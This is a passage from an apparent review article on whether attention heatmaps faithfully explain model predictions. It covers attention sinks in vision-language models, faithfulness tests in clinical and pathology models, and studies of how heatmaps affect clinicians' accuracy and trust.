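Vision-language models convert an image into tokens and pass them to a language model along with a question. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten of these models using photographs in which the relevant object covers 0.3% to 0.4% of the image. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times an even share of the attention.

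In seven of the models, a few such tokens received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention from the question to the image. Most of the same tokens remained sinks when Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, so a viewer can learn little about the question from their brightness on a heatmap.

The language model seems to be the main cause of image sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the in-image attention in the first and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues found that an image sink's key points in much the same direction as the key of the text sink, which is usually at the start of the prompt. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key in four models, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the in-image attention.

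They also measured how much the sinks contributed to the attention output at the layer where sinks were strongest. In the table, "relative length" is the length of the sinks' combined weighted value vectors divided by the length of the attention output. "Alignment" compares the direction of the output with and without the sinks, where 1 means the direction is unchanged.

| Model | Share of in-image attention | Relative length | Alignment |
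|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, the sinks took 29% to 77% of the in-image attention, but their contribution to the output was only 3% to 16% as long as the output vector itself. In the three Gemma-4 models, a similar concentration of attention supplied most of the output. The sinks' contribution can be longer than the output because other tokens' vectors partly cancel it.

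The difference seems to arise because most layers in Gemma-4 let a token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text. The question is too far from the text sink to attend to it, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead, and these have value vectors of ordinary length. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted within the limit, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Shrinking also made the images coarser, so the attention limit may not explain the whole drop.

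In Qwen3-VL-8B, a single bright patch in an empty corner of a heatmap adds almost nothing to the layer's output, and a reader can ignore it. In Gemma-4, the same kind of patch could make up most of that output. The attention weights look alike in both cases, so an overseer can't tell whether the patch matters unless someone has checked the value vectors.

Even a sink that dominates one layer's output may have little influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues edited the keys of sinks to make them attract less attention, then measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, with 0 meaning no change. For Gemma-4-12B, the figure was 0.53 on one set of images but only 0.002 on another, and they have not explained the difference. The edit hardly reduced the concentration of attention in Gemma-4, so neither result establishes how much its sinks affect the answer.

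In the first four models in the table, the same edit removed the sinks from the map, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The attention went back to the text sink, not to the object.

### Whether sinks are idle

These results suggest that image sinks do very little in most of the models. But interfering with sinks did considerable damage in other experiments. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers and found some sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Setting those vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image. Stopping other tokens from attending to the sinks changed it much more, probably because softmax then gives the weight to tokens with longer value vectors. Attending to these sinks therefore helps the model keep out irrelevant information from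 other tokens.

Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token. Zeroing these sinks changed the final representation substantially. Swapping in a sink's value vector from a different image changed it much less, so most of what the sinks added was the same for every image. If medical models behave similarly, a bright patch on an X-ray's attention map could affect the output but carry almost no information about the patient.

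Su and colleagues describe similar evidence from language models, in which a sink acts as a constant that the model adds to every token's output. When researchers trained GPT-2 with an explicit constant of this kind, the model did not develop sinks.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tried to remove sinks from two models that process video, audio and text. They set the largest entry of each sink's key to zero, which eliminated most of the attention to it. Accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in SALMONN2+.

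Zhang and colleagues probably saw no such loss because they removed only the extra sinks in the image and left the text sink to absorb the attention. Yoo and colleagues suppressed the main sink, which typically includes the first token. Neither study found that removing sinks made a model clearly more accurate.

Heavy attention to a sink doesn't mean that a whole head is dispensable either. When Yoo and colleagues switched off individual heads in Qwen2.5-Omni, removing one with 76% of its attention on sinks improved the overall result by 1.4%, while removing another with 78% worsened it by 3.9%.

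### Models designed to have fewer sinks

Developers can also train a model that has less need of sinks. One common method multiplies each head's output by a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates for each token:

$$\text{output}=g\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

In gated attention, a head's gate can be near zero when its output isn't needed, whatever its attention weights are. Su and colleagues report an experiment in which gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and also improved performance. They list Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 as using gated attention. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned bias that absorbs unneeded attention, and the developers of LongCat-Flash discouraged sinks during training.

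That list dates from April 2026, so it omits later releases. Sinks still occur in recent models, as the October 2026 results for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 show.

Gating should make attention maps of language models look much cleaner, but it also removes a useful sign that a head is adding little. In an ordinary model, that sign is usually a heavy weight on the start marker, such as 0.97. In a gated model, the head might put 0.9 of its weight on "pain" but have a gate of 0.02, so it adds almost nothing. A display that leaves out the gate would still show "pain" in a strong colour. When a learned bias absorbs some of the attention, the weights on the visible words can sum to much less than 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 would hide this.

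Gating may not clean up image maps. Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with and without it. Gating eliminated sinks with very short value vectors, which averaged 0.25 per image without it, but raised the number of sinks that add a shared vector from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Some vision transformers have registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Most of the attention that would otherwise go to sinks in the image goes to the registers instead. A display can omit the registers, but the model still has sinks there.

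Having fewer sinks didn't make a model better in these experiments. The version with the fewest shared-vector sinks classified 54.9% of everyday photographs correctly, compared with 60.2% for the unmodified model.

### Raising attention to function words

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya's *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested whether increasing attention to function words and punctuation would help a model use earlier text. They added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before softmax, in all heads and layers. At the highest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. The rise is modest given that adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4 before softmax normalizes the weights.

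The extra attention produced no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and it appeared to worsen results in LLaMA-3.2-3B by up to 5.0 percentage points. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens, for a net effect of about zero.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter through the information in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive. Another of their experiments supports the claim about vectors. Inserting commas between clauses harmed predictions less than inserting random words, especially 40 to 80 tokens away. However, they also inserted the random words at random positions, so placement may explain part of the difference.

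The evidence is limited in several ways:

- All the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters.
- The results for the two LLaMA models come from only two random seeds each.
- Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. They acknowledge that sinks could have absorbed the added attention at longer distances, where many of the null results occurred.
- They report effects as changes in "degradation", which they define formally only for attention, so it is unclear exactly what the percentage points measure.

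They also argue that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts, but their main comparison doesn't support this. Attention fell more steeply in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA-3.2-1B also retrieved fewer facts (58.5% against 84.0% at a distance of 80 tokens), as we would expect if attention did matter.

The intervention is therefore weak evidence that attention is unimportant in general, but it is a reason not to assume that more attention would give a word more influence.

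### What a display does with a sink

The designer of an attention display has to decide whether to keep the sink, hide it, or hide it and rescale the remaining weights. The table shows two invented heads that process the same note. The first places 0.30 of its weight on the words, and the second places 0.03.

| Token | First head | Second head | Either head, sink hidden and rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
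| Start marker | 0.70 | 0.97 | hidden |
| "denies" | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.60 |
| "chest" | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| "pain" | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

If the display keeps the sink and gives full colour to the largest weight, "denies" appears at 26% of full colour for the first head and 2% for the second. The words look faint, and a clinician might conclude that the model ignored the note. Hiding the sink without rescaling keeps the difference between the heads but leaves the words faint. Rescaling the remaining weights makes the words easy to read, but the two heads then look identical, although the second was almost inactive. Showing the sink's share of attention beside the map would let readers tell them apart.

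Hiding sinks also requires the software to identify them correctly, which it can't do reliably from attention alone. Zhang and colleagues tried removing every image token that received more than 100 times an even share of attention. In two models without strong sinks, about 85% of the tokens above that threshold were inside the object the question was about, so the rule removed the part of the map that a reader would most want to see.

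Editing the sinks' keys worked better. In the four models where it cleared the map, the most-attended image token was never inside the object before the edit, but was inside it on 16% to 72% of images afterwards. The cleaned maps were also more useful for choosing which part of an image to show the model again in close-up. For Qwen3-VL-8B, close-ups chosen from the raw map missed the object in 78% of cases, compared with 10% for those chosen from the cleaned map. Across 28 comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points with cleaned maps and 2.9 with raw ones.

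This is good evidence that removing sinks makes a map better at pointing to relevant parts of an image, but much weaker evidence about why the model gave its original answer. The edit did not increase the attention on the object, which became the brightest spot only because the sinks were removed.

Some methods move the sinks' attention onto the rest of the image instead. When Zhang and colleagues did this in Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times. A reader would see a map focused much more strongly on the right object, but the model's accuracy stayed the same.

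## How attention maps fare in tests on medical models

Two studies of models that make predictions from patient records seem to disagree about attention. *When Attention Fails* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) concludes that it is an unreliable way to interpret predictions for clinical decisions. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attention is efficient and faithful "when leveraged properly".

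### Two studies of patient records

Yadav and Subbian trained an LSTM with attention 1,000 times, each time from a different random starting point. The models read a long series of measurements to predict whether a patient would die or which severity group the patient belonged to. For the same patient, the attention scores differed significantly among the 1,000 models. Visual inspection of the attention weights also showed that the models did not consistently focus on the same measurements at the same times.

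Fan and colleagues used records from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital dataset, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained StageNet (a recurrent network), StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer) and a transformer. They compared six explanation methods on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency to measure faithfulness.

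One of the six methods was gradient-weighted attention, developed by Chefer and colleagues. It works only on the two models with attention, so it was tested on six combinations of model and task. It beat a random ranking of the inputs in all six combinations and beat integrated gradients in four. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as each input moves from a reference value to its actual value. The two methods were about equally faithful overall, but gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster.

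Its other good results are less impressive because some of the competing methods did badly. LIME, which estimates importance by switching inputs on and off, did worse than the random ranking in three of nine combinations. SHAP, a related method, always did better than the random ranking, but running it on all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would have taken an estimated 300 hours.

| | Yadav and Subbian | Fan and colleagues |
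|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Death, severity group | Death, length of stay, ketoacidosis |
| Models with attention | LSTM | StageAttn, transformer |
| What the map shows | Attention weights | Attention weights multiplied by gradients |
| Test | Compare maps for one patient across 1,000 models | Remove inputs from one model and measure the effect |
| Result | Maps differ between models | Maps identify inputs that affect the prediction |

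These results are compatible. Suppose one model predicts death mainly from a rising creatinine level and another mainly from falling urine output, both of which are signs of kidney failure. Faithful maps of the two models would differ, because each would highlight the sign its model relies on. A difference between two models' maps therefore can't show whether either map is faithful to its own model, although Yadav and Subbian also treat the inconsistency as a challenge to faithfulness. Fan and colleagues didn't show that their maps would stay the same after retraining. They also didn't test plain attention weights, so their finding supports only corrected attention.

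The recommendations are harder to reconcile. Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models as a practical way to make them more interpretable. An LSTM with attention is one such model, so a hospital that followed the advice could get maps that change with every retraining. They also say that the added layer did not harm performance. That is roughly true for death and length of stay, but for ketoacidosis the F1 score fell from 0.168 to 0.057. A measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off fell less, from 0.860 to 0.845.

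Attention may be more trustworthy for general patterns than for individual patients. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that an anaesthetist can't conclude that one moment in a brain recording caused a prediction just because the model gave it a high weight. But the review also describes a model that gave more weight to slow brain waves when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, which fits known physiology. This fit makes the pattern plausible but doesn't test its faithfulness.

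### How a patch with little attention can decide a diagnosis

In pathology, a heatmap made from attention pooling leaves out the classifier that turns the weighted sum of patches into a diagnosis. If the classifier is linear, the slide's score is the attention-weighted average of the scores the patches would get on their own, as in the text models Tutek and Šnajder examined.

Suppose a model distinguishes two types of lung cancer, with a positive score for squamous cell carcinoma and a negative score for adenocarcinoma. For simplicity, the invented slide below has only three patches.

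| Patch | Attention weight | Patch's own score | Contribution to the slide's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | −6.0 | −0.60 |

The total is −0.18, so the model predicts adenocarcinoma. Patch A would be the brightest on the heatmap, although A and B are both evidence for squamous cell carcinoma. Removing C and rescaling the other weights would raise the score to 0.47 and reverse the diagnosis. Removing A instead would lower the score to −0.75 and make the original diagnosis more certain. A pathologist who examined the brightest patch to find out why the model predicted adenocarcinoma would be looking at weak evidence for squamous cell carcinoma.

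*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025) attributes such mismatches to non-linear steps in the network. These steps worsen the problem because they make the effect of one patch depend on the others, but the example shows that a mismatch can occur even with a linear classifier.

The weights also can't show which diagnosis a patch supports, since they have no sign and are normally the same for every diagnosis. Some models have a separate set of weights for each diagnosis, which helps but still leaves out the patch's own score. A map also doesn't show the pathologist which feature of the highlighted tissue mattered. *SCALE* (2026) points out that the relevant features may be spread over a whole slide, in which case a location explains little. It also describes attention as giving greater weight to regions that contribute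 strongly to the prediction, but patch A shows that this isn't guaranteed.

### Comparisons with other heatmaps in pathology

*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to pathology models. LRP starts from the score for a chosen diagnosis and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each step. The resulting patch scores can be positive or negative.

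A slide from a head and neck tumour illustrates the difference between attention maps and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps. The model wrongly predicted that the tumour was negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). The LRP map showed evidence for HPV at the tumour's border and a larger area of evidence against it inside the tumour. A pathologist found a higher density of immune cells at the border, which is a known but not universal sign of HPV. So the model responded to a relevant feature but gave more weight to evidence against the virus. The attention map did not distinguish the two areas or explain the negative prediction.

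Across four datasets, LRP was more faithful than the earlier methods the researchers tested, and its advantage was largest in transformers that predict biomarkers such as HPV status. The researchers were testing their own method, so a broader comparison was needed.

In March 2026, much of the same group published *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), which compared six methods on ten datasets. The models classified slides, predicted a numerical value or estimated survival, and they included attention pooling, transformers and Mamba, a newer architecture that processes patches in sequence. Like Chefer and colleagues, the researchers ran each deletion test twice, removing the highest-ranked patches first in one run and the lowest-ranked first in the other. A faithful map should produce a large gap between the two prediction curves.

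In the benchmark, attention heatmaps were unfaithful in almost all cases. LRP, integrated gradients and a method called Single consistently did better, and which of the three was best depended mostly on the task and the type of model. Single gives the model one patch at a time and uses the prediction as that patch's score. Its success is surprising because it can't detect evidence that depends on several patches together, and it failed along with attention in the 2024 HPV example. The models in the benchmark may have relied less on combinations of patches than researchers expected.

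The comparison puts attention at a disadvantage in one respect. A method with positive and negative scores can rank the evidence against a prediction last, and removing that evidence first keeps the prediction high or even raises it. Attention can't rank evidence this way. That is a defect in an explanation of a diagnosis, but a different one from highlighting patches that have no influence.

Other researchers have asked whether the brightest patches alone are enough to reproduce a prediction. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) notes that attention scores do not directly show this, and *ReaMIL* (2026) adds that the remaining patches are not guaranteed to be uninformative. *GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that existing attention-based methods fail on both counts. Each of the last two papers proposes a replacement, which gives the researchers some reason to find fault with attention. The failures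 are also hard to interpret when a slide has tumour in several places, because the model could reach the same answer from either the bright patches or the others.

Attention maps still take the least computation to produce, but this matters less as the alternatives improve. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) cover large regions of a slide first and examine smaller parts only where covering a region lowers the model's score. Their method needs a median of 176 runs of the model per slide. It ranked tumour patches above other patches about 95% of the time, which is evidence that it points to tumours accurately. They warn that it can miss evidence that appears in more than one place.

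### How much of the gap comes from choosing a diagnosis

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) separated the two defects of attention in a study of breast MRI. Their transformer classified each breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Because attention and rollout can't explain a particular answer, the researchers also made versions of the gradient-based maps that averaged over all three answers and ignored the sign of the gradients.

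Besides a deletion test, they ran an insertion test, which starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first. The figures are areas under the model's confidence curve.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, one answer | 0.336 | 0.621 |
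| Gradient-weighted rollout, averaged | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM, one answer | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Raw attention was clearly better than random in the deletion test, so it contained some information about which patches influenced the model. Gradient weighting improved on it considerably, but only when the map was computed for a particular answer. Averaged over all answers, gradient-weighted rollout was no better than raw attention, and Grad-CAM was worse. Most of the advantage of the gradient-based maps in this study therefore seems to come from targeting a single answer.

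This suggests that, in the pathology studies, attention may be moderately good at finding tissue that affects a model's output but do badly in tests that also measure whether it shows which diagnosis the tissue supports. Nobody has yet confirmed this for pathology. The MRI evidence is also limited, because the test set had only 116 breasts, the model was right 57% of the time, and the ranking of the methods depended on how Poolpol and colleagues removed the patches.

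### Training attention to reflect its effects

*Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that changes how a pathology model learns its attention weights. During training, the method measures how much attention contributes to the prediction by comparing the learned weights with random ones, and it trains the model to increase that contribution. On four pathology benchmarks, the model was about as accurate as strong existing models. The paper also reports that dropping the patches with the most attention reduced this model's confidence more than it reduced the confidence of a model with ordinary attention pooling.

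The same group's second method learns which changes in attention would alter the answer. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, give the model two sets of attention weights that share one classifier. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha L_{\text{diff}} + \lambda L_{\text{near}}$$

The first term rewards the correct diagnosis from the main weights. The second rewards a different prediction from the alternative weights, and the third keeps the two sets of weights close before softmax. α and λ set how much the last two terms count. A pathologist would see one map of the tissue that supports the diagnosis and another of the tissue that would count against it if weighted more heavily.

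Chraki and colleagues tested this on sets of handwritten digits, where the correct evidence is known. In one task, the label depends only on whether a set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. They measured how well the maps ranked the relevant digits, with 100 as a perfect score. For evidence supporting the label, the new method and ordinary attention pooling both scored 86.8. When the measure also covered evidence against the label, the new method scored 89.7 and ordinary attention 53.1. The new method's whole advantage on this task therefore came from its second map, which shows evidence against the label. Ordinary attention has no such map, so Chraki and colleagues used its reversed weights instead.

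In a harder task, the label depends on whether a set contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4. The map's score for supporting evidence rose from 76.9 to 85.7, but the model also classified the sets much better, so part of the map's improvement may be due to the model having learned the task.

On breast cancer slides, dropping the patches with the most attention again hurt performance more than it did with ordinary pooling. The weights may now identify the influential patches more accurately, or the model may rely on fewer patches, so losing any of them does more damage. Comparing each model's drop in performance with the largest drop possible for that model would help to separate these explanations. Either way, the method produces a new model with new attention weights, so an auditor can't use it to check whether the heatmaps in an existing product are faithful.

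### What it means when equally accurate models have different maps

Studies commonly find that attention varies between training runs, and the 1,000 models in *When Attention Fails* are an extreme case. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that the 20% of inputs with the most attention often differed among ten runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw large differences for the discharge summaries of patients without diabetes.

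One explanation is that the models really differ. Medical records contain many correlated measurements, such as creatinine and urine output, so networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different ones. Faithful maps of these networks should therefore disagree. On this view, the instability is useful information about the models, and a map that never changed would be a reason to doubt the method.

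The other explanation is that the models rely on much the same evidence and the maps are wrong. The experiments on text showed that recurrent networks often make much the same predictions with very different attention weights, so two models could both rely on the same drop in blood pressure while their maps highlight different hours.

The tests on handwritten digits give some evidence for the second explanation. Over ten training runs on the task with 8s and 9s, a transformer classified the sets with an average score of 99.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its attention rollout maps averaged 81.6 for supporting evidence, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Only 8s and 9s determine the label, so every run must have learned to use them, and most of the variation probably came from the maps. The standard deviation was only 0.2 with ordinary attention pooling, so such instability is not inevitable.

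The inconsistency that Yadav and Subbian found could come from the maps, the models, or partly from both. Deletion tests on each retrained patient-record model could show which. The maps would be the source if removing the same measurements affected all the models, and the models would be the source if the influential measurements differed along with the maps.

Making attention maps stable doesn't make them faithful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, trained four attention models to identify diabetes in survey data from 33,065 Koreans. They trained each model on ten overlapping parts of the data and compared the average attention given to each variable. All four were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.948 and 0.976. For two of them, attention values from different training runs had average correlations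 of only 0.01 and 0.1. The other two, which treated each attention value as uncertain, had average correlations of 0.99 and 0.66.

But the stable models spread their attention almost evenly. Their average concentration was 0.01, while a perfectly even spread over the 127 inputs would score 0.008. Kim and colleagues had deliberately included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, but it was not among any model's top six variables. Both stable models gave the most attention to how much a person walked, and also ranked flu vaccination highly.

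This doesn't prove the models ignored glucose. The models multiplied each input by its attention value. Kim and colleagues had scaled ordinary inputs to between 0 and 1 but recorded missing ones as 99,999, so an attention value of 0.01 on a missing input would add about 1,000 to the sum, while 0.05 on an ordinary input would add at most 0.05. Even if the attention ranking is consistent, it can't show which inputs drove these predictions.

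Other explanation methods can be unstable too. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. For two patients who were already in circulatory failure, the maps from gradient-based and removal-based methods changed markedly between predictions five minutes apart. Yadav and Subbian recommend methods that learn a mask over the record and can require it to change smoothly over time. Clinicians would then see steadier maps, but some of that steadiness would come from the smoothness requirement itself, so the maps would still need a deletion test.

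The cause of the instability matters when a hospital updates its software. If the instability comes from the maps, a clinician may see a different explanation for the same patient even though the model still uses the same evidence. If the models use different evidence, the new version may be as accurate on past patients but fail in different circumstances, such as when a ward stops measuring urine output. A changed map would then be a useful warning, because the difference would not show up in the accuracy figures.

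## What heatmaps do to clinicians' accuracy and trust

Experiments on how people use heatmaps measure four things. Accuracy is how often the person's final answer is right, and confidence is how sure the person is of it. Stated trust is what people say about the AI in a questionnaire. Overreliance is following the AI's advice even when it is wrong. It can be seen only in cases where the AI is wrong, because when the AI is right, people who follow all its advice act the same as people who follow only its good advice.

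Most of the evidence concerns Grad-CAM and other gradient-based maps rather than attention weights. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging models. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 and attention maps in two. Findings about how people react to Grad-CAM maps probably apply to attention maps too, because the two look much the same on a screen. Any benefit that depends on the map being right is less likely to apply, because attention did worse than several other methods in deletion tests on medical models.

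### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people and physicians in separate experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, and the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. Xu and colleagues chose Grad-CAM although the prediction model was a vision transformer, whose attention they could have displayed.

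Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each format.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

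Heatmaps made very little difference to clinicians' accuracy, and nearly all of the benefit and harm came from the AI's prediction. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding a heatmap raised accuracy by 0.9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 0.7 points when the AI was wrong.

In every row, the loss from wrong advice is about 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain from right advice. The gain and the loss grew together, most of all with written explanations, which suggests that the richer formats mainly made people follow the AI more. An explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad would have increased the gain and reduced the loss. People were still more accurate overall with the AI's advice because it was right five times out of six. On these figures, an AI that was right less than about 62% of the time would have made them less accurate overall, assuming they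 followed it just as readily.

### Primary care physicians

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typing up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. The physicians' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, and this figure rose by 21.5 percentage points when they had its help. Accuracy improved most with the prediction alone and least with written explanations, with heatmaps in between, but direct comparisons of the formats showed no significant difference.

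Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever format they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes. Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that incorrect advice did not mislead clinicians.

This is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears. Physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose, whereas the lay people had started at almost 70%. The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. Copying the AI every time would have given the right answer in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first choice was right in roughly 33%, and their top three included the right answer in roughly 60%. A general reluctance to follow the AI would produce the same result as skill at spotting its errors.

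To check whether the task's difficulty explained the result, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. They classed anyone who was right only when the AI was right as "deferential", and found more deferential people among the students. But someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the diagnosis would also fit that definition, so the comparison partly measures knowledge. The same problem affects their finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%).

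The physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps and with written explanations, by around 3% each. That rise may have been justified, since their accuracy increased far more. The difference in significance also does not establish that these two formats raised confidence more than the others did. More worryingly, when the AI was wrong, heatmaps and all the other formats except written explanations weakened the match between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy.

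### Whether the person or the AI goes first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Others saw the advice with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Final accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the AI's suggestion came first. The difference was about half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, neither significant. Yet according to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The detailed results offer only modest support for this. Among lay people, the share classed as deferential was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI's suggestion came first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase, 19 points,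 occurred with written explanations, not heatmaps.

Even so, the researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This seems sensible, because it leaves a record of their independent judgment and makes any change of mind visible. But it means a heatmap can't show a busy reader where to look first, which is one of its main attractions. The recommendation fits better with software such as Paige Prostate, which marks a location only after the pathologist has reviewed the slide.

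### What a heatmap adds once the prediction is known

Many studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who see both a prediction and a heatmap, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues introduced them one at a time in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to classify the tumour in each of 25 brain MRI scans as a glioblastoma or a less aggressive glioma. For each scan, the neurosurgeons answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a heatmap.

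The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image. Jin and colleagues chose it because, of the 16 methods they compared, it best reflected how the model reached its decisions. Unlike most studies of this kind, theirs therefore had some evidence that the heatmaps were faithful to the model.

The neurosurgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The AI alone scored 88.0%, and the neurosurgeons did not significantly outperform it even with both kinds of help.

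The study also gives counts of individual decisions, so readers can separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. The table shows how often the neurosurgeons were correct.

| | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 86.0% | 56.2% |
| With prediction | 91.3% | 47.2% |
| With prediction and heatmap | 91.9% | 48.3% |

The prediction caused some overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the neurosurgeons gave up eight of the 50 correct answers they had reached alone. The heatmap had almost no effect on this. After seeing it, they changed only 13 of 759 answers, nine correctly and four incorrectly. When the AI was wrong, they corrected three answers and made two correct ones wrong. Ud Din and colleagues point out that 31% of all 13 changes were mistakes, but that is only four decisions.

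Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed to help because they gave no reasons and described no clinical features. A bright region shows that the model used part of a tumour, but not how it interpreted that part. The neurosurgeons' ratings suggest that a strange-looking map was a poor sign that the prediction was wrong. On a 0-to-10 scale of agreement with their clinical judgment, one map for a correct prediction scored 3.1, while another for a wrong prediction scored 4.1.

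The study was not a randomised trial, and its fixed order may have understated the effect of the heatmaps. The neurosurgeons had already answered twice before they saw a heatmap, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. But in the skin experiment, each group of lay people saw only one format, with the heatmap shown alongside the prediction, and the heatmap made a similarly small difference.

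Two thirds of the neurosurgeons asked for an explanation on fewer than 30% of scans, and requests were more common when the AI disagreed with their first answer. A heatmap that appears on request would suit most of them, but clinicians might never open it when they and the AI make the same mistake.

### Whether heatmaps expose bad advice

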